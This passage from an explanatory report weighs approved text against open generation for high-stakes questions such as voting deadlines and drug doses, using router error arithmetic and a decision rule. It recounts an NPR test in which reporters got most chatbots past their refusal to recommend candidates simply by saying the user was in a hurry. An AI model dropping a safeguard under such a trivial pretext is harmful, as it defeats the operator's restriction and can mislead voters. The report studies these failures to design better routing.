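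All this depends on the router. If it doesn't recognise a high-stakes question, the user gets an ordinary generated answer, however good the approved library is. Few companies publish how often that happens. Anthropic has published a related figure. When asked about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time.

Suppose a router sends 92% of 1,000 voting questions to approved text that is wrong 1% of the time, and the other 80 questions go to a model that is wrong 14% of the time. Users would get about 9 wrong answers from the approved text and 11 from the model, so more than half of the errors would come from the 8% of questions that the router missed.

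The router can also flag ordinary conversations by mistake. Anthropic told NPR that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 100 such requests. If the router wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would catch about 1,000 ordinary conversations, ten for every real request. Those users would get a stiff or irrelevant reply.

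An operator can use the decision rule to balance the two errors. Suppose a high-stakes message has an H of 50 and an ordinary one has an H of 1. With the original inputs, approved text is worth 1.893 more than open generation for the high-stakes message and 0.214 less for the ordinary one. If p is the probability that a message is high-stakes, the router should choose approved text when

1.893p > 0.214(1 − p)

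which means whenever p is above about 10%. The router should therefore restrict many messages that are probably harmless.

Stakes can also rise during a conversation. In NPR's own test, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates. Reporters got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and four of the five chatbots produced lists of candidates within two or three prompts. A router that judges each message alone could easily miss "I'm in a hurry, just give me the list." The router needs to read the whole conversation and, once it restricts a subject, keep the restriction until the subject changes.

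Even a perfect router can't help if the approved source doesn't cover the request. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots on addresses in every US county, found significant errors despite OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. OpenAI describes its vetted data as covering voting requirements and locations and doesn't mention lists of candidates, so a request for a voter guide may have gone beyond that data. Some of the guides may also have been made before the data went live.

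### Less generation or better models

People who work on these systems disagree about where to put their effort. Ive and colleagues want to minimise generation. They argue that most researchers try to make models write better and neglect when models should write at all. They have in mind text such as doses and contraindications, where a small change in wording can cause serious harm. Better models would strengthen this approach too, because they would choose passages more accurately and recognise more of the questions the library covers.

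The case for relying on better models rests partly on how much they have improved. General models gave useful answers 2–10% of the time in the 2024 study, and two years later they matched or beat specialised tools in some tests. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that scale and general reasoning may matter more than specialisation. A fixed library also cannot answer questions that nobody anticipated, whereas a better model can answer them from the day it is released. On this view, operators should let the model write and add retrieval, citations and output checks to catch its mistakes.

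The evidence favours approved text for voting deadlines today, and open generation for tasks such as rewriting an email. For tasks between these two, the choice depends mostly on how low the open system's error rate is and whether the operator can prove it. For questions with an H of 50, under the original inputs, open generation is the better choice only if its error rate is below about 1.3%. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 230 answers in a row without an error to be reasonably confident of that, and would have to repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the facts changed.
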